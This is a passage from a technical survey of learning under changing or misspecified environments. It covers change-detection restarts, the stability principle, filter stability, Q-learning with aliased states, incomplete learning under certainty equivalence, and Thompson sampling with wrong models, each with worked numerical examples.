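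The logarithms matter a great deal. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the thresholds of MASTER's two tests. With rewards between 0 and 1, neither test can measure a gap above 1, but for a million steps the thresholds are at least 15.6 and 5.2, so no change could trigger a restart. Both tests can work only if the horizon is at least 1.24 billion steps, or at least 143 billion with the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a choice between two options. On shorter horizons, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

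The regret bound has the same weakness. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that for every horizon T up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, the bound exceeds T, the most any learner could lose. For a million steps, it is at least 1.4 billion. In their simulations, methods that restart when a quickest change detector raises an alarm did consistently better. These detectors aim to signal a change as soon as possible with few false alarms.

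*DAL* (2025) turns this idea into a general method for bandits in which the environment stays fixed between sudden changes. A change detector monitors the data and restarts an ordinary learner when it raises an alarm, so the method needs no advance knowledge of the changes. A later paper, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), extends the approach to non-stationary bandits in general. It also reports that a recently identified error in MASTER's regret analysis invalidates the published proof, and therefore compares with MASTER only in experiments. If so, MASTER has no valid published proof of the rate above. Other work also supports learning at the optimal rate without knowing V. Wei and Luo credit specialised algorithms from 2019 with near-optimal results for simpler bandit problems. For optimisation from noisy loss values, *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary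 Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) states a bound of order d²V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms, for d-dimensional outputs and unknown V.

### The stability principle

When the learner can evaluate past data under any output, it can choose its window directly. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose taking the longest window whose answer does not look significantly worse than the answers from shorter ones. At each step the learner:

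1. computes the best output for the last k periods, for every possible window length k;
2. compares each window with every shorter one by testing both outputs on the data in the shorter window;
3. rejects the longer window if its output does worse there by more than a threshold, which reflects the noise expected in the shorter window;
4. uses the longest window that passes all its tests.

For estimating a mean under squared error, the difference in loss is the squared distance between the two windows' averages. Suppose a target stayed at 0 for 900 steps and then jumped to 2, where it has been for 100 steps. Let the threshold for a window of i steps be ln(1,000)/i, and ignore the noise in the averages. The average of all 1,000 observations is 0.2, and its squared distance from the recent average of 2 is 3.24, far above the 100-step window's threshold of 0.069, so the learner rejects the full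 window. A window of 115 steps has an average of 1.74 and just passes, so the learner keeps 15 outdated observations and drops the other 885.

With this method, a learner that doesn't know how the environment changes can keep its regret within logarithmic factors of the best possible, if the losses are strongly convex or have limited slope. The guarantee assumes independent batches of data in each period, and the learner needs a sensible estimate of the noise to set the thresholds. It also has to store the history and compare many pairs of windows, about half a million after 999 periods in the basic version.

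Huang and Wang tested the method on nurse scheduling, using records of emergency visits in New York City. Schedules based on data from more than six months back cost twice as much as those based on only the previous week's. Their method reduced costs by 3 to 64 per cent compared with various alternatives. The low end of that range suggests that a well-chosen fixed rule can do nearly as well, but the hospital would have to know which rule to choose.

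Some results from 2026 measure change by the target's path length, the total distance it travels, instead of the variation budget. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives an algorithm that does not need the path length or the noise level as input and allows noise with infinite variance. For any given heaviness of the noise, its regret is within a constant factor of the best possible. That factor may be large, since the proven limit on it is 20 times another constant. The target's path must also be fixed before learning starts.

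Tracking can also fail when the learner's own movement is limited. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (2026) caps the total distance the learner may travel at S. If S is below a small constant multiple of the target's path length, average regret may not vanish even when the path length grows more slowly than T. If S grows faster than the path length plus the width of the space, gradient descent with a suitable gain makes average regret vanish. The learner does not always need to travel as far as the target, however. If the target flickers between two neighbouring points, the learner can stay between them with little extra loss per round.

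### An opponent who knows the learner's rule

Without any limit on change, no deterministic learner can track every environment. Suppose the learner uses a deterministic rule to forecast the probability of heads at each step from past outcomes alone. An opponent who knows the rule can compute each forecast and choose the outcome with the lower probability, or either outcome if the forecast is one half.

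The learner then gives the actual outcome a probability of at most one half at every step. Its log loss per step is at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while a competitor who knows the sequence has zero loss. Dynamic regret over T steps is therefore at least T ln 2. If outcomes are coded as 0 or 1 and the learner uses its probability of a 1 as its estimate, the estimate is off by at least one half at every step. Exact and average tracking therefore both fail, and the error is bounded only because the estimate and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1.

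More memory or computing power does not help the learner, because the argument requires only that the rule be deterministic. Since the rule determines every forecast, the opponent can calculate the whole sequence of outcomes before the first step, without waiting to see the forecasts.

The fatal sequence can be very simple. If a learner starts with a forecast of one half and then forecasts the share of heads so far, its fatal sequence is tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. A learner with a hypothesis for alternating outcomes would soon predict that sequence perfectly, but it would have a different fatal sequence. Adding the fatal sequence to a Bayesian learner's hypothesis class doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged learner has a new one. Suppose the added sequence gets a prior weight of one in a million. The mixture inequality then limits the learner's total loss on that sequence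 to 13.8 nats. But on the sequence the opponent chooses, the enlarged learner loses at least 0.69 nats per step, which exceeds that limit after 20 steps. The two sequences must therefore differ, so a Bayesian learner's class always leaves some environment out.

Randomness gives only partial protection. A learner that has to guess heads or tails can toss a fair coin of its own, and an opponent who must choose before seeing the result can then make it wrong only half the time. The learner can't guarantee better than that because, as Helmbold and Long point out, no algorithm can expect to be right more than half the time if the opponent picks each answer at random.

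A variation budget removes the problem even if the opponent reacts to every move. Besbes and colleagues note that their analysis still applies when the opponent picks each loss after seeing the learner's past outputs, as long as the total change stays within V. Suppose the learner sees every outcome without noise and has to output 0 or 1 under squared error. Each change in the outcome uses 1 unit of the budget. With V = 10, the opponent can change the outcome only ten times in a million steps, so a learner that repeats the last outcome makes at most 11 mistakes. The opponent would need a budget of almost a million to make that learner wrong at every step.

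## What happens when the learner leaves out part of the environment's state?

Most environments follow some regular law, but a learner can still fall behind if its model omits a variable that the law depends on. For example, the learner may model only a target's position when the target also has a velocity.

### A missing velocity

Suppose the target moves by 0.05 each step and the learner uses a constant gain of 0.1. The estimate settles 0.05 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.45 behind the target, by the lag formula for a steady drift. Adding 0.45 to every estimate would remove this error, but the learner's model has no variable for this correction.

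The error is much larger if the velocity changes. Suppose the velocity starts at zero and changes at every step by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, and the observation noise again has variance 1. The lag is still roughly nine times the velocity, but the velocity is now a random walk, so the variance of the lag grows without limit. The learner's mean squared error is about 8 after 1,000 steps and 81 after 10,000. With any constant gain below 1, the learner eventually does worse than it would by repeating the last observation, which gives a mean squared error of 1.

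A learner that also estimates the velocity works as follows:

1. It predicts the new position by adding its velocity estimate to its position estimate.
2. It subtracts this prediction from the new observation to get the prediction error.
3. Its new position estimate is the prediction plus a fraction K of the error.
4. Its new velocity estimate is the old one plus a much smaller fraction κ of the error.

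For this target, the Kalman filter's gains settle at K = 0.132 and κ = 0.0093. The mean squared error of its position estimate settles at 0.132, however fast the target is moving by then.

With the same gains, this learner has no average lag behind a target that moves by 0.05 at every step. The velocity estimate changes by κ times the prediction error, so it can settle only when the average prediction error is zero. If the target accelerates by 0.001 per step, the velocity estimate has to rise by 0.001 per step too, which requires an average prediction error of 0.001/0.0093, or about 0.107. The position estimate is then about 0.093 behind after each update. To remove that lag, the learner needs a third variable, for the acceleration.

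### The internal model principle

Control engineers call the general rule the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham stated it in 1976 for linear systems. Suppose a controller has to keep a system's output on a moving target, even if the system's properties change slightly. It can hold the error at zero only if it receives the error as feedback and contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the target's movement. A target with constant velocity requires two accumulating variables, and one that follows a sine wave requires an oscillator of the same frequency. The single bit that let a learner follow the target alternating between 1 and −1 is a copy of this kind.

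The principle also applies to disturbances. If a car's cruise control sets the throttle only in proportion to the current speed error, the car settles below the chosen speed on a long uphill stretch. If it also adds up past errors, the car returns to the chosen speed, because the sum comes to represent the constant pull of the hill.

The error vanishes only if the copy is exact, but a nearly exact copy removes most of it. If the learner with two variables wrongly assumes that the velocity fades by 1 per cent per step, it lags behind the constant-velocity target by 0.041 on average, compared with 0.45 for the learner that leaves out velocity.

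Leaving out part of an input's effect produces a bias instead of a lag. *Robustness, Weak Stability, and Stability in Distribution of Adaptive Filtering Algorithms* (Fitzpatrick, Yin and Wang, 2011) studies constant-gain filters that fit a linear model to a system with an additional nonlinear term. For small gains, the estimate settles near the true parameter plus a bias. With one input u, the bias is the average of u times the missing term, divided by the average of u². More data do not reduce the bias, because the missing term depends on the input and does not average out like noise.

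For example, suppose the output is θ(u + 0.1u³) plus noise and the filter's model is θu. The estimate settles 6 per cent above θ if the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 54 per cent above θ if they are spread evenly between −3 and 3. Changing the range of inputs therefore moves the estimate, even though the relation between input and output stays the same.

### When errors fade and when they accumulate

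The lag of 0.45 also follows from contraction, like the earlier bounds for moving targets. If each update multiplies the distance between the estimate and the right answer by at most ρ < 1, and model error adds at most ε per update, the distance is at most ε/(1 − ρ) in the long run. When the model leaves out velocity, ρ is 0.9. The target's unmodelled step adds 0.05 to the distance, and the update reduces this to 0.045, so ε is 0.045 and the bound is 0.045/0.1 = 0.45.

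When a ship's navigator works out the position only from speed and heading, no such contraction shrinks earlier errors. If the speedometer reads 0.1 knots too high, the estimated position is off by 2.4 nautical miles after one day and 24 after ten.

### Filtering a hidden state with the wrong model

When the target is a hidden state with several possible values, the learner holds a belief, which is a probability for each value. Suppose a machine is either working or jammed and switches state with probability 0.1 each minute. A sensor reports the state once a minute and is correct 80 per cent of the time. If the learner's probability for "working" is p, it first allows for a possible switch, which turns p into 0.1 + 0.8p. It then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of "working" by 4 if the sensor reports "working" and divides them by 4 if it reports "jammed".

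A filter is stable if it recovers from a wrong starting belief. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review the conditions for this, including a theorem by McDonald and Yüksel. The theorem compares two learners that use the same correct model and receive the same reports but start from different beliefs. Each update multiplies the expected total variation distance between their beliefs by at most

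ρ = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_Q),

provided that the wrong starting belief does not rule out anything that the right one allows. Here δ_T measures how much the hidden state forgets in one step. For any two current states, take the smaller of the two probabilities of each possible next state and add these up. The lowest such sum over all pairs of states is δ_T. The quantity δ_Q is the same measure for the sensor's reports. If ρ is below 1, the wrong starting belief fades exponentially.

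If the machine changed state with probability 0.3, δ_T would be 0.6 and δ_Q would be 0.4, so ρ would be 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. With the actual probability of 0.1, δ_T is 0.2 and ρ is 1.28, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The filter is still stable, which can be shown by measuring distance as the difference between the two learners' log-odds. A report adds the same amount to both log-odds, so the difference does not change. Allowing for a possible change of state shrinks the difference to at most 0.8 of its previous value.

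Kara and Yüksel give a general version of this result, using a distance called the Hilbert metric. Every update shrinks this distance by at least a fixed factor, whatever the report, if every report is possible in every state and the probabilities of moving to any given state do not depend too strongly on the current state.

Because this contraction holds for every update, it also limits the error that a wrong model can cause. Suppose the learner's model assumes the sensor is right 85 per cent of the time. Each report then changes the learner's log-odds by 1.73 instead of 1.39, so the wrong model adds an error of at most 0.35 per step. With ρ = 0.8, the total error stays below 0.35/0.2, or about 1.74, so in the long run the learner's odds are wrong by at most a factor of 5.7. The actual error can be much smaller. After many reports of "working" in a row, the correct probability is 96.4 per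 cent and the learner's is 97.7 per cent, a difference of 0.44 in log-odds.

Contraction can fail even when the hidden state's distribution stops depending on where it started. Suppose a walker starts in a red room on a ring of four rooms whose walls are alternately red and blue. Every minute the walker either stays or moves one room clockwise, with equal probability, so in the long run every room is equally likely. An observer sees the colour of the walls without error. Every move changes the colour, so the observer can count the moves exactly, but the colours never reveal which of the two red rooms the walker started in. An observer who initially gives one red room a 90 per cent probability will therefore always give 90 per cent to the room the walker would have reached from there.

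In this ring, a tiny model error accumulates. Suppose the walker crosses to the opposite room, which has the same colour, with probability 0.001 per minute, and the observer's model leaves this out. Starting from any given belief, one update with the wrong model adds an error of at most 0.002. But an observer who was rightly certain of the starting room, and has stayed certain of the walker's position since, has a 43 per cent chance of being wrong after 1,000 minutes. The correct filter cannot locate the walker either, but it assigns a probability close to 50 per cent to each of the two rooms.

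Informative observations can also make a filter forget its starting belief. Kara and Yüksel describe a condition they call one-step observability. For a finite number of states, it requires that no state's report probabilities are a weighted sum of the other states' report probabilities. The ring doesn't meet this condition because it has four rooms but only two colours. If the condition holds, the learner's forecasts of the hidden state recover from a wrong starting belief, but the theorem does not limit how long that takes.

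This second route does not protect a learner with a wrong model of the sensor. Suppose a part is permanently either faulty or sound, and a test comes out positive 60 per cent of the time for a faulty part and 50 per cent for a sound one. With the correct figures, a learner recovers from any starting belief that rules out neither state. But suppose the learner thinks a faulty part tests positive 75 per cent of the time. If the part is faulty, the learner's log-odds for "faulty" fall by an average of 0.034 per test, and it becomes certain that the part is sound. As in Berk's theorem, the learner settles on the hypothesis closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and 60 per cent is closer to 50 than to 75. Because the learner's model treats the part as unchanging, the learner never discounts the evidence it has misread.

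A model that is almost right can also lead to very bad decisions. Kara and Yüksel report that even if a sequence of models approaches the truth for every fixed state and action, the policies optimal under those models may not approach the best performance. For example, let an action be any number between 0 and 1, and let the nth model be wrong only at the action 1/n, where it predicts a large reward that does not exist. For any fixed action the models are eventually right, but an optimiser using the nth model always chooses 1/n and never gets the reward. Performance does approach the best if the predictions also approach the truth when the chosen action changes from model to model and converges.

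### Q-learning with aliased states

In reinforcement learning, a learner chooses actions, receives rewards and tries to maximise its total reward. Usually a reward k steps in the future counts only γᵏ as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When action a leads to state s′, the learner updates the entry:

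new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + gain × (reward + γ max Q(s′, ·) − old Q(s, a)).

This is the recursive update from the start, with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state in place of the observation.

The standard convergence proofs assume that the state is Markov, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A learner that leaves out part of the environment's state cannot rely on this assumption. It works with a summary of the history, such as its latest observation, and two histories with the same summary may lead to different futures, which is called aliasing. The agent state includes both the summary and the table, but the learner uses only the summary to tell situations apart.

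Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that Q-learning can converge without the Markov property. The numbers of summaries and actions must be finite, and the learner must try every action in every summary infinitely often, with a gain that shrinks as one over the number of tries. The process does not have to be stationary, but for each pair of summary and action, the average reward and the frequencies of the next summaries must converge. The table then converges to the optimal values of an imaginary Markov environment whose rewards and transition probabilities are these limits.

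The averages depend on how the learner explores, and following the table's policy may change them. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes an environment with two actions, A and B, that gives a reward of 1 when the action differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise. Alternating therefore gets 1 per step. Suppose the learner gives every history the same summary, uses γ = 0.9, and explores by choosing A at random 90 per cent of the time and B otherwise. B then usually follows A, so its average reward is 0.9, while A's is 0.1. By the convergence theorem, the table settles at 9 for B and 8.2 for A. The learner therefore expects a discounted total of 9 from always choosing B, but that policy gets no reward after the first step.

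Choosing each action with equal probability would earn 0.5 per step, but a Q-table recommends a fixed action for each summary. In *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Majeed and Hutter cite a 1994 result by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan that covers both problems. When different states share a summary, the best policy may have to be random or change over time, and it can be arbitrarily better than the best policy that always takes the same action for a given summary.

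A longer memory helps if old observations soon stop mattering. In the alternating environment, the learner needs only its last action. More generally, it can use the last N reports and actions as its summary. Kara and Yüksel show that the policy Q-learning then finds has an expected loss of at most 4ρᴺ/(1 − γ)² if costs lie between 0 and 1 and the filter forgets at the rate ρ of McDonald and Yüksel's theorem. With ρ = 0.64 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 4.6 for N = 10 and 0.05 for N = 20, while the highest possible total cost is 10. But with two possible reports and two actions, there are about two million summaries for N = 10 and two trillion for N = 20, and the learner has to try every action in each of them many times.

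### Different dynamics with the same values

Majeed and Hutter proved in 2018 that Q-learning can find the true optimal values despite aliasing, provided that any two histories with the same summary have the same optimal value for every action. The histories can still differ in their rewards and in what happens next. Rewards must also be bounded, and the learner must keep returning to every summary.

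The proof follows the expected update for each history. This update reduces the table's largest error to at most γ times its previous size, and it leaves only the table of true values unchanged. Every expected update therefore moves the table towards the true values, even if the dynamics differ from step to step. The condition is also necessary in a simple sense, because if two histories share a summary but have different optimal values, their single table entry cannot hold both.

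One example has four states and no choice of action, and the learner's summary groups the states into two pairs. In one pair, the first state gives no reward and always leads to the better pair, while the second gives a reward of about 0.24 (for γ = 0.9) but leads there only half the time. The reward exactly offsets the lower chance of reaching the better pair, so both states have a value of 4.74. In simulations, Q-learning converged to the right values. In another example, the chance that the environment accepts the learner's input depends on the share of inputs it has accepted so far, so the dynamics depend on the whole history. Q-learning still converged, because the rewards again offset the differences in the dynamics.

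Such exact offsets are unlikely outside a constructed example. Szita, Takács and Lőrincz proved an approximate result in 2002. Q-learning still finds a near-optimal policy when the transition probabilities change at every step, as long as those probabilities stay within a small range around fixed values. A hidden variable that changes the transition probabilities only slightly therefore does little harm.

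Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at every step the distribution of the next state is within a total variation distance of 0.001 of its fixed version. With γ = 0.9, values can differ by at most 10, so the variation changes the expected update by at most ε = 0.9 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.009. The update contracts errors by the factor ρ = 0.9, so by the ε/(1 − ρ) bound the table's error stays below 0.009/(1 − 0.9) = 0.09 in the long run. A policy that follows such a table can lose up to 2 × 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8 out of a possible 10 in the fixed version of the environment. If the variation is ten times as large, the bound on the loss is 18, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 10.

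### A guarantee for any environment

Dong and colleagues give a guarantee that applies to every environment and depends on how much aliasing distorts the values. The distortion Δ is the most that the optimal value of any one action can differ between two histories with the same summary. It is zero under Majeed and Hutter's condition. In the alternating environment it is 1, because repeating the last action delays the stream of rewards by one step.

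They measure performance by the average reward per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their learner is a form of Q-learning with two additions. Each update includes a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the action more often, so that it does not give up on an action too soon. The discount factor also rises over time, so that the learner plans further and further ahead. With S summaries and A actions, its regret over T steps compared with the best possible policy is at most

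(120√(SA ln(2T²)) + 5τ)T^(4/5) + 4ΔT,

plus smaller terms. Here τ is the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the summary. From any starting point, that policy's expected average reward over T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. The distortion in this bound is the largest one over all planning horizons of at least τ steps.

Dividing by T shows that in the long run the learner earns at most 4Δ less per step than the best possible policy. The bound does not include the number of environment states or the time needed to evaluate the best possible policy. The alternating environment shows that the dependence on Δ is unavoidable, because Δ is 1 there and the best fixed choice of action for the single summary earns exactly 1 less per step than alternating does.

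The guarantee is of little use for predicting the learner's early performance. With two summaries and two actions, the first term alone exceeds T, the most any learner could lose, until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. The learner's planning horizon grows only as the fifth root of time, so it needs about 100,000 steps to plan 10 steps ahead and ten billion to plan 100 steps ahead. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that regret bounds of this kind are usually very weak predictors of actual performance.

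Their simulation of a service station is more encouraging. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs \$0.50, while slow service is free but has a one-half chance after each step of needing another. The arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, which is in effect the station's reputation. If all twelve were served in one step, a new customer arrives at every free step, but if even one took longer, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The learner's summary records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation.

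Always giving slow service earns about \$0.09 per step, while consistently fast service restores the reputation and earns \$0.50. But at the low arrival rate caused by slow service, fast service would earn only \$0.05, so a learner that treats the arrival rate as fixed has no reason to switch. A learner that tries fast service on a few customers does not switch either, because a dozen quick services in a row remain very rare. In simulations, the Q-learning agent eventually improved on slow service. This took a very long time with the settings from the proof, but was much faster with smaller bonuses and a smoother schedule.

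Other methods that use the same summaries can do far worse, even if they know the environment's dynamics. Dong and colleagues adapt an example by Van Roy in which the environment spends nearly all its time in two main states, 1 and 2, but also has many side states. The learner's summary records only whether the state's number is odd or even. At each step, the environment jumps to a random state with probability 0.01. Otherwise, odd side states lead to state 1 and even ones to state 2. In state 2, the learner can either stay, for a reward of −0.9, or move to state 1, for a reward of zero. Each visit to an odd side state gives a reward of −0.01, and each visit to an even one gives 0.01 if the learner chooses the action that would move it from state 2 to state 1. (These numbers are illustrative.) Staying in state 2 has no benefit, so the best policy never does so and earns an average reward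 of zero. The distortion is only 0.01.

Fitted value iteration, a form of approximate dynamic programming, repeatedly computes the values of randomly sampled states and fits one value to each summary. If it samples all states equally often, nearly all its samples are side states. It therefore treats an even state as giving a reward of 0.01 and leading to another even state, and an odd state as giving a reward of −0.01 and leading to another odd state. With γ = 0.99, these rewards add up to about 0.50 for even and −0.50 for odd. Staying in state 2 then seems to be worth 0.985 more than leaving, so the resulting policy stays despite the 0.9 penalty. It loses at least about 0.45 per step, which is at least 45 times the distortion.

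This multiple has no upper limit. Dong and colleagues show that the loss can grow in proportion to the distortion times the averaging time of the resulting policy, and the averaging time can be arbitrarily long. Their Q-learning agent avoids this growth and in this example would lose at most 0.04 per step in the long run. It learns from the states it visits, which are almost always states 1 and 2.

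## What if the learner's own actions shape the data it learns from?

The Q-learner in the alternating environment settled on values that depended on how it explored. A similar dependence arises whenever a learner acts on its estimate, because the estimate determines the action, the action determines what the learner observes, and the observation changes the estimate. A wrong estimate can then lead the learner to collect data that never correct it, even if the environment is fixed and the learner's model is right.

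### A learner that stops learning

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study a learner that estimates a parameter by least squares and then acts as if the estimate were exactly right, a rule known as certainty equivalence. One of their applications is drug dosing. A physician knows the average response to a standard dose but not how much a different dose changes it. Let xₜ be the difference from the standard dose and yₜ the difference from the standard response, so that

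yₜ = θxₜ + εₜ.

In the main example, θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the best action for a given θ is x = θ − 1. The learner starts with x = 1. At each step it estimates θ and subtracts 1 from the estimate to get its next action.

The least-squares estimate is the sum of all xₜyₜ divided by J, the sum of all xₜ². In recursive form,

new estimate = old estimate + (xₜ²/J) × (yₜ/xₜ − old estimate).

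This is the usual update with a gain of xₜ²/J, so the gain depends on the learner's action. If every action is the same, the gain is 1/t and the estimate is a plain average. If the action is zero, the response is pure noise and the gain is zero. An estimate of exactly 1 leads to an action of zero, so it stays at 1 forever.

Keskin and Zeevi simulated 2,000 runs of 10,000 steps each. In about 20 per cent of the runs, the estimate settled at 1 instead of the true value of 2.5, and it was still there after 30,000 steps. In theory, only two outcomes are possible: either J grows without limit and the estimate converges to the true value, or J stays finite and the estimate converges to 1. Keskin and Zeevi call the second outcome incomplete learning and prove that it has a positive probability for every true value other than 1.

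The learner doesn't need to hit 1 exactly, because estimates near 1 tend to move closer. Suppose J is 10 and the estimate is 1.1, so the action is 0.1. The next update multiplies the estimate's distance from 1 by

1 + 0.014 + 0.3z,

where z is a standard normal variable. The 0.014 comes from the true effect of the drug and the 0.3z from noise. Random multiplication of this kind shrinks a quantity over time, since a rise of 30 per cent followed by a fall of 30 per cent leaves only 91 per cent. The noise alone would shrink the typical distance by about 5 per cent per step, which outweighs the 1.4 per cent push towards the true value. As the distance shrinks, so does the push, but the effect of the noise stays the same. The squared actions then have a finite sum, and J stops growing.

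The learner's estimate is also likely to pass near 1. The first estimate has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 3, so it falls below 1 in about 31 per cent of runs. In those runs, the estimate has to cross 1 to reach 2.5, and it slows down as it approaches 1.

If the learner knows in advance that θ cannot be 1 and restricts its estimates to a range that excludes 1, it always finds the true value. Such a restriction is harder to find when the learner also has to estimate a second parameter, the average response at x = 0. An action equal to the average of its past actions then leaves the estimated slope unchanged, and this average moves over time. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation of this case, the actions settled at many different values instead of the best one, 1.1. The route-planning app that always sends half the drivers down one road has the same problem, because its data fit any slope.

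The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the learner sometimes takes an action that its estimate does not recommend. Robbins proposed scheduled experiments for bandit problems in 1952, because a learner that always picks the option with the best average so far can get stuck on a poor one. Rothschild showed in 1974 that even an optimal Bayesian learner may stop experimenting before it finds the best option if it discounts future rewards, since the immediate reward it would give up may outweigh what it expects to gain later.

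### When a changing parameter helps

The learner can stay trapped even when the parameter moves. Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise from 2.5 to 4.5 and fall back, by 0.001 per step, and about 20 per cent of runs still settled at 1. They prove that incomplete learning has a positive probability whenever the parameter stays within fixed bounds and eventually remains a fixed distance above 1. This happens because the learner observes only the product θx, so when x is close to zero, a change in θ has almost no effect on the data. Steady variation in x prevents incomplete learning because it supplies information whatever the value of θ.

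Larger random movements made the problem worse. When the parameter followed a random walk with steps of variance 1, about 45 per cent of runs settled at 1 because the walk kept returning close to that value.

Movement away from 1 does help. In another simulation the parameter was

θₜ = 1 + √(8 ln(t + 1)),

which reaches about 9.6 after 10,000 steps. More than 96 per cent of runs followed it. As the parameter moves away, the drug's effect grows relative to the noise, so even a small action is informative. Keskin and Zeevi prove a general version, in which the parameter has to stay above 1 + √(κ ln(t + 1)) for a large enough κ. It must also eventually stop decreasing and stay below a similar curve with a slightly larger constant. For a tolerance of 5 per cent, the estimate then eventually stays within 5 per cent of the parameter with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

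Keskin and Zeevi present the simulation as a case of this theorem, but for that tolerance and noise level the theorem's formula requires κ to be at least 410, and the simulation uses 8. At κ = 410, the parameter would have to reach about 62 by step 10,000. The simulation therefore suggests, but does not prove, that much slower drift is enough. Keskin and Zeevi describe the square root of the logarithm as a product of their proof technique, so the true critical rate is still unknown.

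### Forgetting as a substitute for exploration

The learner can also avoid the trap without forced exploration by limiting its memory. Keskin and Zeevi's modified learner works as follows:

1. It holds its first action for a fixed number of steps.
2. It estimates θ from those steps alone and computes its next action from the estimate.
3. It holds the new action x for w steps, where w is the smallest whole number for which wx² is at least ν ln(t). Here t is the step at which the window ends, and ν is a constant chosen in advance.
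4. It discards all earlier data, estimates θ again from the latest window and returns to step 3.

These windows adapt to the amount of information in each action, unlike the windows used earlier for drifting targets. With ν = 250, an action of 1.5 after the first 200 steps requires a window of about 760 steps, while an action of 0.5 requires about 9,100. In either case, the noise in the next estimate has a standard deviation of less than 0.08, so the learner gets an accurate estimate even from a poor action.

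The modified learner's estimate converges to the true value in any fixed environment of this kind. If the parameter changes, the probability of incomplete learning is still zero, provided that the parameter eventually stays on one side of 1 and the share of time it spends near 1 shrinks to zero. In simulations of the fixed example, more than 95 per cent of runs ended within 5 per cent of the true value. Some of that success must come from the starting conditions, because the modified learner began with 200 observations at x = 1, which already placed the trap about seven standard deviations from the true value. The original learner chose its second action after a single observation.

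This safety requires a long window. An action of 0.1 would need about 317,000 steps, during which the physician would keep giving a dose close to the standard one.

For a parameter that moves away from 1 without limit, along any path close to a concave curve, Keskin and Zeevi prove only that the ratio of the estimate to the parameter stays between two positive constants. This guarantee is weaker than bounded-error tracking, because an estimate that is always half the parameter would satisfy it even though its error would grow without limit. The guarantee becomes a limit on the percentage error if the upper and lower bounds on the parameter's path are close together.

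### Two wrong models

So far the learner's model has contained the truth. When every model is wrong, more data can also make the learner abandon whichever one it is using. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out the possible outcomes for Thompson sampling, a popular rule for balancing exploration and reward. At each step, the learner draws a model at random from its posterior, takes the best action under that model and updates the posterior by Bayes' rule.

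Suppose there are two actions, whose rewards have fixed means and normal noise of variance 1. Model A predicts an average reward of 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 2. Model B predicts the reverse. Let g₁ and g₂ be the true averages. Each use of action 1 changes the log-odds of A against B by Δ₁ on average, and each use of action 2 changes them by Δ₂, where

Δ₁ = g₁ − 0.5 and Δ₂ = 0.5 − g₂.

If the learner gives A a probability p, it takes action 1 with probability p, so the expected change is pΔ₁ + (1 − p)Δ₂. An action that pays more than 0.5 supports the model that recommends it, and one that pays less undermines that model. This gives three regimes:

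| Regime | True averages | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Long-run belief | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Certain of A or certain of B | 0 or 0.2 |
| Uniform dominance | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Certain of A | 0 |
| Self-defeating | 0.3 and 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Never settles | 0.067 |

In the self-confirming case, both actions give rewards above 0.5, so whichever model gets ahead leads the learner to take actions whose results support that model. Early luck determines which model wins. If B wins, the learner keeps taking action 2 and gets 0.7 per step instead of 0.9. It remains certain that action 1 gives no reward and almost never tries it.

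Starting from equal probabilities, A wins in roughly 70 per cent of runs, using a continuous approximation of the log-odds. An appendix by Dai and colleagues gives a closed formula for this chance, which yields 33 per cent here, but the formula calculates the belief at which the expected change is zero. That belief falls as the evidence for A gets stronger. The proof of their main theorem instead defines the chance as the probability that the log-odds rise without limit, which has no simple formula.

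Under uniform dominance, both actions produce evidence for A, and the learner becomes certain of it. Regret per step goes to zero in the example because A correctly predicts which action is better. Dai and colleagues' summary for two actions lists zero regret for this regime, but a model can be closer to the truth and still rank the actions wrongly. Suppose A predicts 1 and 0.8, B predicts 0 and 0.6, and the true averages are 0.7 and 0.9. A is closer for both actions, so the learner becomes certain of A and always takes action 1. It loses 0.2 per step, even though B correctly ranks action 2 higher.

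In the self-defeating case, both actions yield less than 0.5. The more probability the learner assigns to A, the more often it takes action 1, which yields less than A predicts and moves the belief towards B. The same then happens to B. Dai and colleagues prove that the belief's probability distribution converges to a fixed one that covers the whole range between 0 and 1, but the belief itself never converges to a single value.

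In the long run, the log-odds neither rise nor fall on average, so the share p of steps with action 1 must satisfy −0.2p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 2/3. The learner loses 0.2 on each of the remaining steps, an average of 0.067 per step overall. It does not spend most of its time near p = 2/3, however. By the same continuous approximation, it is more than 95 per cent sure of one of the two wrong models about 30 per cent of the time.

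### Berk-Nash equilibrium and cycles

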